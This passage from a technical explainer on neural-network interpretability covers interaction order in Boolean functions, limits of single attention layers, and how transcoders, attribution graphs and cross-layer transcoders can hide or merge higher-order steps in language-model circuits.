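For example, if three bits are on, the first three gates output 1 and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The second layer only adds and subtracts the gate outputs, so it has order 1 in them.

How much of each gate's variance lies at order n? In +1/−1 variables, the coefficient on the product of all n variables is the average, over all inputs, of the gate's output times that product. The product equals (−1)ˢ, and C(n, j) inputs have exactly j ones, so the coefficient for the gate [s ≥ k] is

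(1/2ⁿ) × Σ (−1)ʲ C(n, j), summed from j = k to n.

Replacing C(n, j) with C(n−1, j−1) + C(n−1, j) makes neighbouring terms cancel. Only one term remains, so the coefficient is (−1)ᵏ C(n−1, k−1)/2ⁿ.

For n = 100 and k = 50, the order-100 coefficient has size about 0.040. Its square is 0.0016 and the gate's total variance is 0.248, so about 0.6 percent of the variance is at order 100. About 64 percent is at order 1, because each of the 100 single-variable coefficients has the same size as the order-100 coefficient. These sizes are equal for every k, so no gate can have more than 1 percent of its variance at order 100.

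In the alternating sum, these top coefficients reinforce each other. The sign of the coefficient alternates with k, but so does the sign of the gate in the sum, so all the contributions are negative. Their sizes add up to

[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, n−1)]/2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁻¹/2ⁿ = ½.

This is all of parity's top coefficient, since parity with a 0/1 output equals ½ minus half the product of the variables. The order-1 coefficients have the same sign in every gate, so they cancel in the alternating sum. As a result, all of parity's variance is at order 100.

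Small errors in the gates can therefore destroy the output. Removing the order-100 term from every gate would change each gate by at most 0.0016 in mean squared error, but the sum would then be ½ on every input.

This network also shows why the Nisan–Szegedy bound doesn't automatically apply to a layer inside a network. The output is always 0 or 1 and has order 1 in the gates, yet it depends on 100 of them. If the gates could take all 2¹⁰⁰ settings, the bound would allow the output to depend on at most one gate. But only 101 settings can occur, because whenever one gate is on, all the gates with lower thresholds are on too.

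### Pairs and triples in one attention layer

The limit on interactions prevents a single attention layer of limited size from doing a specific task. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) compares two problems on a sequence of N whole numbers. In Match2, the network has to mark each number that belongs to a pair whose sum is a multiple of a fixed number M. In Match3, it has to do the same for triples.

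One attention head can solve Match2 with queries and keys of only three entries. The network turns each number x into an angle, 2πx/M, and sets the queries and keys so that the score between positions i and j is proportional to cos(2π(xᵢ + xⱼ)/M). This score is highest exactly when xᵢ + xⱼ is a multiple of M. If the scores are multiplied by a large enough constant, softmax puts almost all the attention on matching positions. If there is no match, the attention goes to an extra blank token, so an MLP can tell the two cases apart.

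Match3 is much harder for one layer. Suppose the layer has H heads, m entries in each query, key and value, and p bits of precision. Sanford and colleagues proved that such a layer cannot solve Match3 on sequences of large length N if m × p × H is at most cN/log log N, for some constant c. They allow the MLPs before and after the attention to compute any function of a single position's contents, so the limit comes from the exchange of information between positions.

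The proof uses a communication problem called set disjointness. Alice and Bob each have a string of about N/2 bits and want to know whether there is any place where both have a 1. In the worst case, they have to exchange about N/2 bits. They can turn their strings into a Match3 problem by setting the first number to 0 and each filling in half of the remaining numbers. For a 1 in place i, Alice writes i and Bob writes M − i. For a 0, they write a number that cannot complete a triple. The first number then belongs to a matching triple exactly when both strings have a 1 in the same place.

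If one attention layer could solve Match3, Alice and Bob could use it to solve their own problem. Each head's output at the first position is a ratio of two sums over positions, so Alice and Bob can each compute the sums for their own half and exchange only the totals. This takes about m × p × H × log log N bits. For a small layer, that is far fewer than the N/2 bits their problem requires, so one small layer cannot solve Match3.

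Each term in these sums involves at most one position besides the first, so attention cannot compare Alice's numbers with Bob's. The MLP that follows could compare them, but only if attention brought it enough information about the whole sequence. A wide enough layer could bring that much information, so the limit on order matters only because the layer's size is also limited.

The theorem may not apply to real models. Sanford and colleagues cite GPT-3, which has a context of 2,048 tokens and m = 128. With 16-bit numbers (p = 16), m × p is already 2,048 for a single head, so the theorem's condition fails unless c is well above 1.

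A second layer can also make some triples easier to detect. For the inputs used in the proof, two layers with one small head each are enough, because the first can detect pairs and the second can check whether any were found. Two layers are also enough if two members of each triple are always next to each other, since the first layer can add up neighbours. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that small transformers with any modest number of layers cannot solve the general problem, but they did not prove it. They suggest that language rarely requires solving the general problem, because a model can often link a subject, verb and object by using local clues and combining two words at a time.

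Allowing higher-order interactions in the layer removes the obstacle. Sanford and colleagues show that one head of third-order attention, which scores triples of positions, solves Match3 with five entries per query. Experiments with trained models support this. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) compared standard attention with third-order attention and with triangle multiplication, an operation on representations of pairs. On a version of Match3, standard attention consistently lagged behind both as the amount of training data and the number of layers increased.

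### Chained lookups and depth

A limit on depth can also matter. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a task in which each lookup determines the next. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a. The previous a is followed by b, so one lookup gives b. The b before that one is followed by c, so two lookups give c.

A transformer of constant width can follow a chain of k lookups in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down), whereas following it one step at a time would take k layers. Once every position has found the target of its own lookup, the next layer can fetch that target's target. Repeating this covers two steps, then four, then eight, much as the order doubles in the parity tree.

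Sanford and colleagues also show that the depth must grow at least in proportion to log k if m × H grows more slowly than k. This lower bound depends on the unproven but widely used conjecture that distinguishing one large cycle from two smaller ones takes a logarithmic number of rounds of parallel computation.

Training transformers with two to six layers on chains of up to 16 lookups, in sequences of 100 letters, produced the same pattern. Models with four layers did well on up to four lookups, those with five on up to eight, and those with six on all 16. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate targets in the theoretical construction.

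A one-layer transformer can also solve the task by writing out intermediate results as extra tokens. It needs at least k extra tokens unless its size grows in proportion to N/k⁶.

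## What do transcoders and attribution graphs measure on one prompt?

An attribution graph shows how much each active feature contributes, on one prompt, to the weighted sum that each later feature receives. It doesn't show whether the later feature activates only when it receives those contributions together or would activate with any one of them, so it doesn't determine interaction order. Interaction order also depends on the features' thresholds, the features that stayed inactive, and what the network does with other inputs.

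### Transcoders

The previous sections used networks whose gates and weights were known. In a trained language model, researchers first have to find features to use as the variables. One tool for this is the per-layer transcoder, a wider layer that learns to reproduce the output of one MLP layer from the same input while keeping most of its own units at zero. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses these units as the features of a circuit.

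A transcoder computes its output in three steps.

1. For each feature, the encoder takes the dot product of the layer's input with that feature's encoder vector and adds a bias. The result is the feature's pre-activation.
2. An activation function sets low pre-activations to zero and passes on the rest.
3. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's decoder vector and adds up the results, along with another bias.

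Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the MLP layer's output, plus a penalty that keeps the number of active features small. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer for the Qwen-3 language models. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) drop the penalty and keep only the 48 largest activations.

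Dunefsky and colleagues used ReLU as the activation function. Ameisen and colleagues used JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, had adopted for sparse autoencoders, a related tool that reconstructs activations instead of a layer's computation. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise.

JumpReLU's threshold removes small activations without shrinking larger ones. A feature's pre-activation is often slightly positive when the thing it represents is absent, and ReLU lets these small values through. Lowering the bias would remove them too, but it would also shrink the activations that should be there. With a threshold of 0.5, JumpReLU turns 0.4 into 0 and leaves 2 unchanged. So the activation of a feature that fires doesn't reveal its threshold.

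### A weight that stays the same on every prompt

Features in different layers interact through the residual stream. When a feature fires with activation a, it adds a times its decoder vector to the stream. A later feature at the same token position takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder vector, so it receives

a × (decoder vector of the earlier feature · encoder vector of the later feature).

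Dunefsky and colleagues point out that only the first factor depends on the prompt. The second is a fixed weight, computed from the transcoders without running the model. For example, if the two vectors have a dot product of 0.5, an activation of 4 adds 2 to the later feature's pre-activation, and an activation of 6 adds 3.

Without transcoders, the effect of one feature on another across an MLP layer depends on which neurons are active. An experiment on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames helps activate a later feature. It wouldn't show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish feature could fire without activating the later one. With transcoders, the fixed weights show which other features would push the later one up. Whether they would push it past its threshold still depends on its other inputs.

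When an attention head carries the contribution from one token position to another, it multiplies the contribution by its attention weight. That weight depends on the prompt, so the split is complete only for features at the same position.

### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP layer with a transcoder gives a replacement model, but its errors change the output. Ameisen and colleagues remove these errors by building a separate model for each prompt. Their transcoders each write to several layers, but the same procedure works with one transcoder per layer.

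1. Run the original network on the prompt. Record the output of each MLP layer, the attention patterns, and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the network divides the stream to keep its scale stable).
2. Replace each MLP layer with its transcoder.
3. At each layer and token position, subtract the transcoder's output from the recorded MLP output and add the difference back as a constant.
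4. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values.

The result is the local replacement model. Its activations and output scores match the original network's exactly, but only on this prompt, because the constants from step 3 would be wrong for any other prompt. The match follows from the construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore reserve the strongest claims about a feature for cases where someone has intervened on it and measured the change in behaviour.

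The attribution graph has a node for each token's initial encoding, each active feature, each reconstruction error and each likely output. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph can't be traced back past them. When Ameisen and colleagues graphed a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

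### Why the edges add up

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the weight between the two features in the local replacement model. Yang and colleagues write this weight as a product of the source's decoder vector, a matrix and the target's encoder vector. The matrix adds up all the routes from one feature to the other, either directly along the residual stream or through attention heads, but not through other features.

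The incoming edges add up because everything between the features is now linear. The stream is a sum of what the embeddings, transcoders and error terms have written to it. An attention head with a fixed pattern takes a fixed weighted sum of linear projections of the stream, and dividing by a fixed number is also linear. The input to the target feature is therefore a sum of separate vectors, one from each source, and the dot product with the encoder vector turns it into a sum of numbers. This gives

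pre-activation of t = sum of all edges into t + a constant.

The constant comes from the biases. Yang and colleagues leave it out of their formula, but *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to diffusion models, includes it as an "effective" bias.

In the local replacement model, a feature's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features, so it has order 1 in them. The feature's activation may not, because JumpReLU is applied after the sum. While the pre-activation stays above the threshold, the two are equal, and small changes in the sources pass through linearly. A larger change can take the pre-activation below the threshold and switch the feature off. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and can diverge from it further away.

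### Identical edges, different orders

Suppose a target feature has two sources, each either on (1) or off (0), and both weights are 1. On this prompt, both sources are on. The graph has two edges of size 1, and the target's activation is 2. The table shows how the target would respond to each combination of sources at two different thresholds.

| Sources that are on | Pre-activation | Activation, threshold 0.5 | Activation, threshold 1.5 |
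|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the second difference is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the activation, x₁ + x₂, has order 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the second difference is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, so the activation, 2x₁x₂, has order 2. The attribution graph is the same in both cases because it describes only the last row of the table.

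If we consider only whether the target is on, the thresholds give OR and AND. Both have order 2, with second differences of −1 and +1 respectively.

The gap widens with more sources. With ten sources, each with an edge of 1, any threshold below 1 gives order 1 and any threshold from 1 up to 10 gives order 10. If the target activates only when at least k sources are on, where k is between 2 and 10, the coefficient on the product of all ten has size 10 × C(8, k − 2). This is never zero; it is 10 for k = 2 and 700 for k = 6, for example. Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the order from 1 to 10 without changing the graph on a prompt where all ten sources are on.

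In a transcoder with ordinary ReLU, the bias acts as the threshold. For instance, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both sources are on and 0 otherwise, so it has order 2. The graph contains a clue to this interaction, because the edges add up to 2 but the activation is only 1. This discrepancy doesn't occur with JumpReLU.

### Thresholds and interventions

The thresholds are parameters of the transcoder, so anyone who has it can look them up. A target switches off when it loses edges that add up to more than its pre-activation minus its threshold. In the example this difference is 1.5 or 0.5, so losing one edge of size 1 switches the target off only in the second case. The graph and the thresholds together therefore determine which sources a feature needs, as long as removing a source changes nothing else.

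A single threshold also can't produce every kind of interaction. Suppose a feature's pre-activation is the sum of one contribution from each of two numbers, and the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Ameisen and colleagues show that it must then be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. The pre-activations for these two pairs have the same total as those for the first two, so they can't both be below the threshold. A single feature therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers.

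When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, an intermediate feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" activates features for sums ending in 5. Suppressing the features for either number's final digit suppressed this whole pathway, as one would expect if the intermediate feature computed an AND.

But the experiment isn't decisive, because Ameisen and colleagues set the suppressed features to the negative of their original values. In the example with two sources, changing one source from 1 to −1 gives a pre-activation of 1 − 1 = 0, which is below both thresholds, so the target switches off whether it computes a sum or an AND. Setting the source to 0 would distinguish the two cases. Ameisen and colleagues chose negative values because setting features to zero often had too little effect on the model's output.

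### Inactive features and other prompts

Attribution graphs normally contain only the features that are active on the prompt, but a feature can matter because something has kept it inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and topics suppress features that make the model say it can't answer. When the model does answer, the "can't answer" features are off, so they are missing from the graph.

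An attribution graph for one prompt can hide an interaction completely. Let x₁ and x₂ be two features for a well-known person, and let u = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) be a "can't answer" feature, which is on only when both are off. If the score for answering is 1 − u, then it equals x₁ OR x₂ and has order 2. On a prompt where x₁ and x₂ are both on, u is 0, so the graph contains no path from either feature to the answer, even though switching both off would change the answer.

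Ameisen and colleagues find such features by comparing pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin". They also suggest looking for inactive features that would become active if one other feature were removed. That search would miss u, which turns on only when x₁ and x₂ are both removed.

A target with ten sources has 1,024 possible combinations of active and inactive sources. Each prompt shows one of them, so the missing rows of the table have to come from other prompts. The fixed weights between features hold for all prompts, but they can imply interactions that never occur. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, Ameisen and colleagues found that a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together. These combinations may not affect what the model does, like the settings in the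 XOR network that its first layer could not produce.

### Adding up influence along paths

Many sources affect the output only through other features. To measure their total influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge (or set the negative ones to zero) and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. They put the results in a matrix A. An entry of A² then adds up the strengths of all two-step paths between two nodes, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges. A³ does the same for three steps, and so on. The total is

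B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The series comes to an end because the graph has no loops, so no path is longer than the number of nodes. The formula on the right holds because multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels everything except I.

In the simplified Dallas example, "Dallas" and "state" activate Texas, and Texas and "capital" activate Austin. If the edges into each node are equal, rescaling makes each one ½. Texas and "capital" then each have an influence of ½ on Austin, while "Dallas" and "state" each have ½ × ½ = ¼.

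These numbers would be the same if Texas and Austin had low thresholds and added their inputs, even though the order of the output in the three words would then be 1 instead of 3. Multiplying edges along a path doesn't reveal the difference because a path has one starting point and enters each node by a single edge. The joint effect of "Dallas" and "capital" involves two paths that meet at Austin, and the matrix B adds their strengths instead of showing whether both are necessary.

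The matrix also has too few entries to describe interactions. For 100 sources and one output, it has 100 entries, while a function of order 3 in 100 variables can have 166,750 coefficients besides the constant. Taking absolute values also loses the signs, so two paths that cancel exactly can both appear influential.

Ameisen and colleagues use the influence scores mainly to prune their graphs. They keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically leaves 10 percent of the nodes and 0.2 percent of the edges.

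To test whether influence predicts real effects, they removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the activations of later features changed in the original network. The average Spearman correlation between influence and effect was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

The result supports using influence to find important features, at least over a few layers, before errors build up. The direct effects of one feature on another were almost certain to match, because the experiment kept attention patterns fixed and both calculations used the same decoder and encoder vectors. The experiment therefore mainly tested indirect effects, which pass through other features.

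The experiment gives little evidence about interaction order because it never removed two features together. Thresholds may account for part of the gap between 0.72 and 1. In the example with two sources, each source has an influence of ½ whatever the threshold, but removing one lowers the target's activation by 50 percent if the threshold is 0.5 and by 100 percent if it is 1.5.

### What frozen attention hides

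Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the attribution graph misses the most important step. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to features for saying "Sally" and to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to the earlier "Sally".

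Small transformers solve this task with an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word after it. In simplified form, let q be 1 if the current word is "Aunt", k be 1 if the word before the copied word is "Aunt", and v be 1 if the copied word is "Sally". The head's contribution to the prediction is q × k × v, which has order 3. Freezing the attention pattern fixes q × k at 1 and leaves only v, which has order 1.

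Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention patterns fixed in their interventions, so those experiments couldn't have revealed the other two variables. A separate calculation that breaks attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features can recover some of this information.

The same problem affected a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. Further investigation found three "correct answer" features that played a crucial part.

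Rhyming couplets written by Qwen-3 models also depend on attention. Near the end of the second line, certain features make the model attend to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyme are active. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that the edges in its attribution graphs leave out effects on attention patterns, and it tests this step separately.

Freezing the normalisation denominators hides another interaction. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream changes the denominator that divides everything else in the stream. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is why the local replacement model often predicts the direction of a change much better than its size.

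### Joint terms along walks

Some attribution methods do produce joint terms by working backwards one layer at a time. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) developed one for graph neural networks in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*. These networks take a graph as input, such as a molecule or the grammatical structure of a sentence, and in each layer the nodes exchange information along the graph's connections.

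Suppose that a value h passes from node J to node K in the first layer and from K to L in the second. If the connections have strengths λ(JK) and λ(KL), this contributes

λ(KL) × λ(JK) × h

to the output, leaving out activation functions. The method first assigns the contribution to the connection between K and L. That score still depends on what K received, so the method attributes the score in turn to the connection between J and K. The result belongs to the whole walk from J through K to L, and it is a joint term in the two connections.

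Schnake and colleagues prove that for networks with piecewise linear layers and no biases, these nested steps give the terms of a higher-order Taylor expansion. The order of the terms equals the number of layers, and the terms sum to the network's output. With biases, the basic method can leave part of the output unassigned. They therefore prefer to replace the simple gradient at each step with layer-wise relevance propagation, an established and more robust rule for passing credit backwards.

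An attribution graph also multiplies along paths, but this doesn't produce joint terms in the node values. The product above has order 2 in the connections but only order 1 in the node values, since it contains a single starting value. Schnake and colleagues show that adding up all the walks that start at the same node gives an ordinary score for that node alone. In the Dallas example, the method would show that the prediction depends jointly on the edge from "Dallas" to Texas and the edge from Texas to Austin, but not that "Dallas" and "capital" have to occur together.

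Joint terms in the connections are still useful when the connections are part of the input. In a sentence sentiment test, methods that scored connections or walks generally did better than methods that scored single words. Schnake and colleagues attribute this to word combinations such as negation.

The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the basic procedure needs a separate pass through the network for each walk. A fully connected graph with 20 nodes has 20⁴ = 160,000 walks through a three-layer network. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) presents algorithms that find the most relevant walks in polynomial time, without calculating all of them.

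### Telling AND from OR

Interventions can distinguish the cases that look identical in an attribution graph. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify the connections in a circuit as parts of AND gates, OR gates or "ADDER" gates, which add their inputs. They combine two kinds of intervention. Noising runs the model on the normal prompt but replaces one activation with its value on an altered prompt. Denoising runs the model on the altered prompt but restores one activation to its normal value.

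For a gate f with two inputs, 1 denotes an input's normal value and 0 its altered value. Noising the first input measures f(1,1) − f(0,1), and denoising it measures f(1,0) − f(0,0). The difference between these is the second difference.

| Gate | Effect of noising | Effect of denoising | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Most methods for finding circuits use only noising, so they can miss some or all of the inputs to an OR gate. Methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of noising miss all of the inputs, because a small change to one has no effect while the other is on. The edges in an attribution graph don't have this problem, since they lead to the pre-activation, but they look the same for OR as for AND.

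Chen and colleagues tested their classification on GPT-2 small, using prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people received something. They removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the output changed. For AND gates, removing one connection had about the same effect as removing two. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. In their examples, AND gates usually combined components with different functions, while the inputs to OR gates almost always had the same function and acted as backups for each other.

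These results don't show how common each type of interaction is. One search method found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, and another found far more ADDER connections. The labels also depend on noising and denoising finding circuits of similar size. If one circuit is much larger, ADDER connections can be mislabeled.

With more than two inputs, even the combined test can fail. Denoising one input measures the coefficient on that input alone in the 0/1 expansion, and noising it measures the sum of the coefficients on all the terms that contain it. These can both be zero. A feature with three edges of size 1 and a threshold of 1.5 is on when at least two of its sources are on, so whether it is on is given by

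x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃.

No source has a coefficient of its own, so turning on one source alone would have no effect. The coefficients on the terms containing x₁ add up to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so removing x₁ while the other two sources are on would also have no effect, and the same is true of x₂ and x₃. A search that permanently removed each source that seemed irrelevant would drop the first, find that the other two were now both necessary, and report a two-input AND gate.

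## How do cross-layer transcoders change the order of each step?

A cross-layer transcoder can merge several low-order steps into one step of higher order and still reproduce the network's output exactly, so the end-to-end order stays the same. When researchers trained one on the small XOR network described earlier, it replaced two steps of order 2 with one step of order 4.

### One encoder and many decoders

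Unlike a feature in a per-layer transcoder (PLT), which writes to the output of a single MLP layer, a feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a separate decoder vector for the layer where it reads and for each later one. Ameisen and colleagues, who used CLTs for their attribution graphs, define the activations at layer ℓ as

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ)),

where x(ℓ) is the residual stream at that layer and E(ℓ) is the encoder matrix. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output adds up contributions from this layer's features and those of all earlier layers:

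ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ),

where D(1→ℓ) is the decoder matrix from layer 1 to layer ℓ, and so on. Training adjusts all the layers together to minimise

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖d‖ × a).

The first sum runs over the layers and compares each estimate with the real MLP output y(ℓ). The second runs over all features and keeps most of them inactive. Here a is a feature's activation, d is the concatenation of all its decoder vectors, and λ and c are constants.

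CLTs take a lot of compute to train because of their extra decoders. A model with 36 layers needs 36 decoder matrices for PLTs but 36 + 35 + … + 1 = 666 for a CLT. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training CLTs. Training one on a 16-layer Llama model with about a billion parameters took them 17 hours on eight H100 processors.

A CLT is meant to record a feature once when several layers build it together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) call this cross-layer superposition in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, two neighbouring layers can each contribute part of the same feature, almost as if they ran in parallel. A feature can also stay in the stream for many layers. In one of their hypothetical examples, two layers together compute the AND of two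 features. Using a separate dictionary for each layer would give 13 features, whereas an ideal cross-layer dictionary would give three. They warned that the simpler causal description "likely differs from that of the underlying model".

### Shorter paths and higher scores

Ameisen and colleagues compared the two designs with 10 million features each. The average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error node. It was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the PLTs.

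The completeness score is a related measure that evaluates each step separately. It is the average share of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. These scores were much closer, at 0.80 and 0.78.

Most of the gap in replacement scores may therefore come from the number of steps. If each step keeps 80 percent of the influence, a path of 2.3 steps keeps about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60. At 78 percent per step, a path of 3.7 steps keeps about 0.40. These values are close to the reported scores, but the calculation is rough because real paths vary in length. A CLT can raise its replacement score by shortening paths, whether or not the original network takes the same shortcuts.

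Other comparisons found smaller differences. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a report on a joint project by five organisations, found that CLTs generally did better than PLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but not dramatically. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two behaved very similarly as replacements for MLP layers in a vision transformer.

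An example from Ameisen and colleagues shows both the benefit and the risk of shorter paths. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaces them all with features in layer 1. Merging this path needn't raise the order of any step, because copying or amplifying a feature has order 1.

But the PLT graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues say that if they happen in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful, meaning it gets the same result by a different mechanism.

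### Two steps become one in the XOR network

Testing for this problem requires a network whose mechanism is already known. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built the two-layer network for (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) by hand, with first-layer neurons e, f, g and h and output neuron i. The four inputs and five neurons each have their own direction in the residual stream.

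They trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs, and trained per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for comparison. The CLT and the PLTs all reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly. The second layer's PLT took only e, f, g and h as input, and its features fired only when the whole expression was true, as in the original network.

With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT never activated a feature in the second layer. It used only eight of its 32 first-layer features. Four of the eight correspond to the four inputs that make the expression true, such as a = +1, b = −1, c = +1, d = −1. Each of these features sets the outputs of both layers directly. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and correct the outputs.

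When the expression is true, only one feature is active. Otherwise two or three are active, and negative decoder weights cancel any positive contribution to the final output. The CLT has in effect replaced the calculation with a lookup table.

| Model | Order of e, f, g, h in the inputs | Order of i in e, f, g, h | Order of the direct step from the inputs to i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2 | 2 | No such step |
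| PLTs | 2 | 2 | No such step |
| CLT | 2 | No such step | 4 |

The end-to-end order is 4 in all three rows. The CLT's direct step could not have a lower order, because i has order 4 in a, b, c and d however it is computed. The product rule implies the same tradeoff for longer circuits of two-valued features. If a CLT uses fewer steps to reproduce a high-order output, at least one of those steps may need a higher order.

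The original network and the CLT respond differently to interventions. When a = +1, b = −1, c = +1 and d = −1, the neurons e and g are on and i equals 1. In the original network, removing e from the second layer's input lowers i to 0, but in the CLT i would stay at 1, because no second-layer feature depends on e. Lange and colleagues found that cutting the connection between the layers breaks the original network, so the second layer does more than add to a feature the first layer computed.

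The replacement score would not reveal this problem. The CLT makes no reconstruction errors on these inputs, so every error node has zero influence and the score would be a perfect 1.

### Why the sparsity penalty favours shortcuts

Lange and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the way training penalises decoder vectors. If a feature has a decoder vector of length 1 for each of N layers, joining them gives a vector of length √N. Before tanh is applied, the penalty for writing to 16 layers is therefore only four times the penalty for writing to one. Sixteen separate features with one decoder each would incur 16 times the penalty.

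The tanh function reduces the shortcut's sparsity penalty further, because it never exceeds 1. If c and the activation are both 1, the penalty is tanh(1) = 0.76 for a feature that writes to one layer and tanh(4) = 0.999 for a feature that writes to 16 layers. Sixteen separate features have a total penalty of about 12.2 (all these figures are multiplied by λ).

The penalty applies only to active features, so the size of a shallow circuit doesn't itself discourage the shortcut, even though a shallow network often needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same function. A lookup table with thousands of entries incurs only a small penalty if one or two are active at a time. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to later layers adds little to the penalty, whereas activating a new feature in a later layer adds that feature's full penalty.

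### Evidence from language models

Google DeepMind (2025) released CLTs for its Gemma 3 models to make multi-step computations easier to decipher. If the XOR result carries over to language models, CLTs could hide some of those steps. Lange and colleagues call this depth collapse and looked for signs of it in two models.

The first was GPT-2 small, for which the researchers trained CLTs and PLTs with 10,000 features per layer on 100 million tokens. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The PLTs had a similar number in each layer, even though the researchers trained them jointly on a combined loss. The difference therefore seems to come from the cross-layer decoders rather than from GPT-2's activations.

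For Gemma 2 2B, they used existing transcoders and measured how much of the positive contribution to the top output came from features up to each layer. With PLTs, the total grew roughly in proportion to depth, whereas with the CLT, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. They report the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another. The CLT and the PLTs came from different groups, so differences in training may account for part of the result.

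Neither measurement can distinguish a shortcut from a feature that the network really computes early and keeps. A CLT should represent such a feature once, in an early layer, and let it write to later ones. We would expect depth collapse to produce these uneven counts, but they don't prove it.

Later work on a larger model found a milder pattern. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B with a fixed total of 360 active features per token, which training could divide freely among the layers. Most went to the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16. But layer 3 received 13.8, more than its difficulty would suggest, and the last layer received only 0.9. Like Lange and colleagues, they attribute this to early features being able to write to later layers with little effect on sparsity.

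A CLT with exactly 10 active features in every layer had a replacement score of 0.577, compared with 0.617 for the flexible version. Zhuo and colleagues did not use interventions to test the faithfulness of either version. Their method may strengthen the incentive for shortcuts, because it ranks features by activation multiplied by the length of the joined decoder vector. A feature that writes to more layers is therefore more likely to be kept.

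Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness by making the same change in the local replacement model and the original network. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers and were slightly worse for larger CLTs. Depth collapse could contribute to these discrepancies, but so could the frozen normalisation.

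### One licence, two explanations

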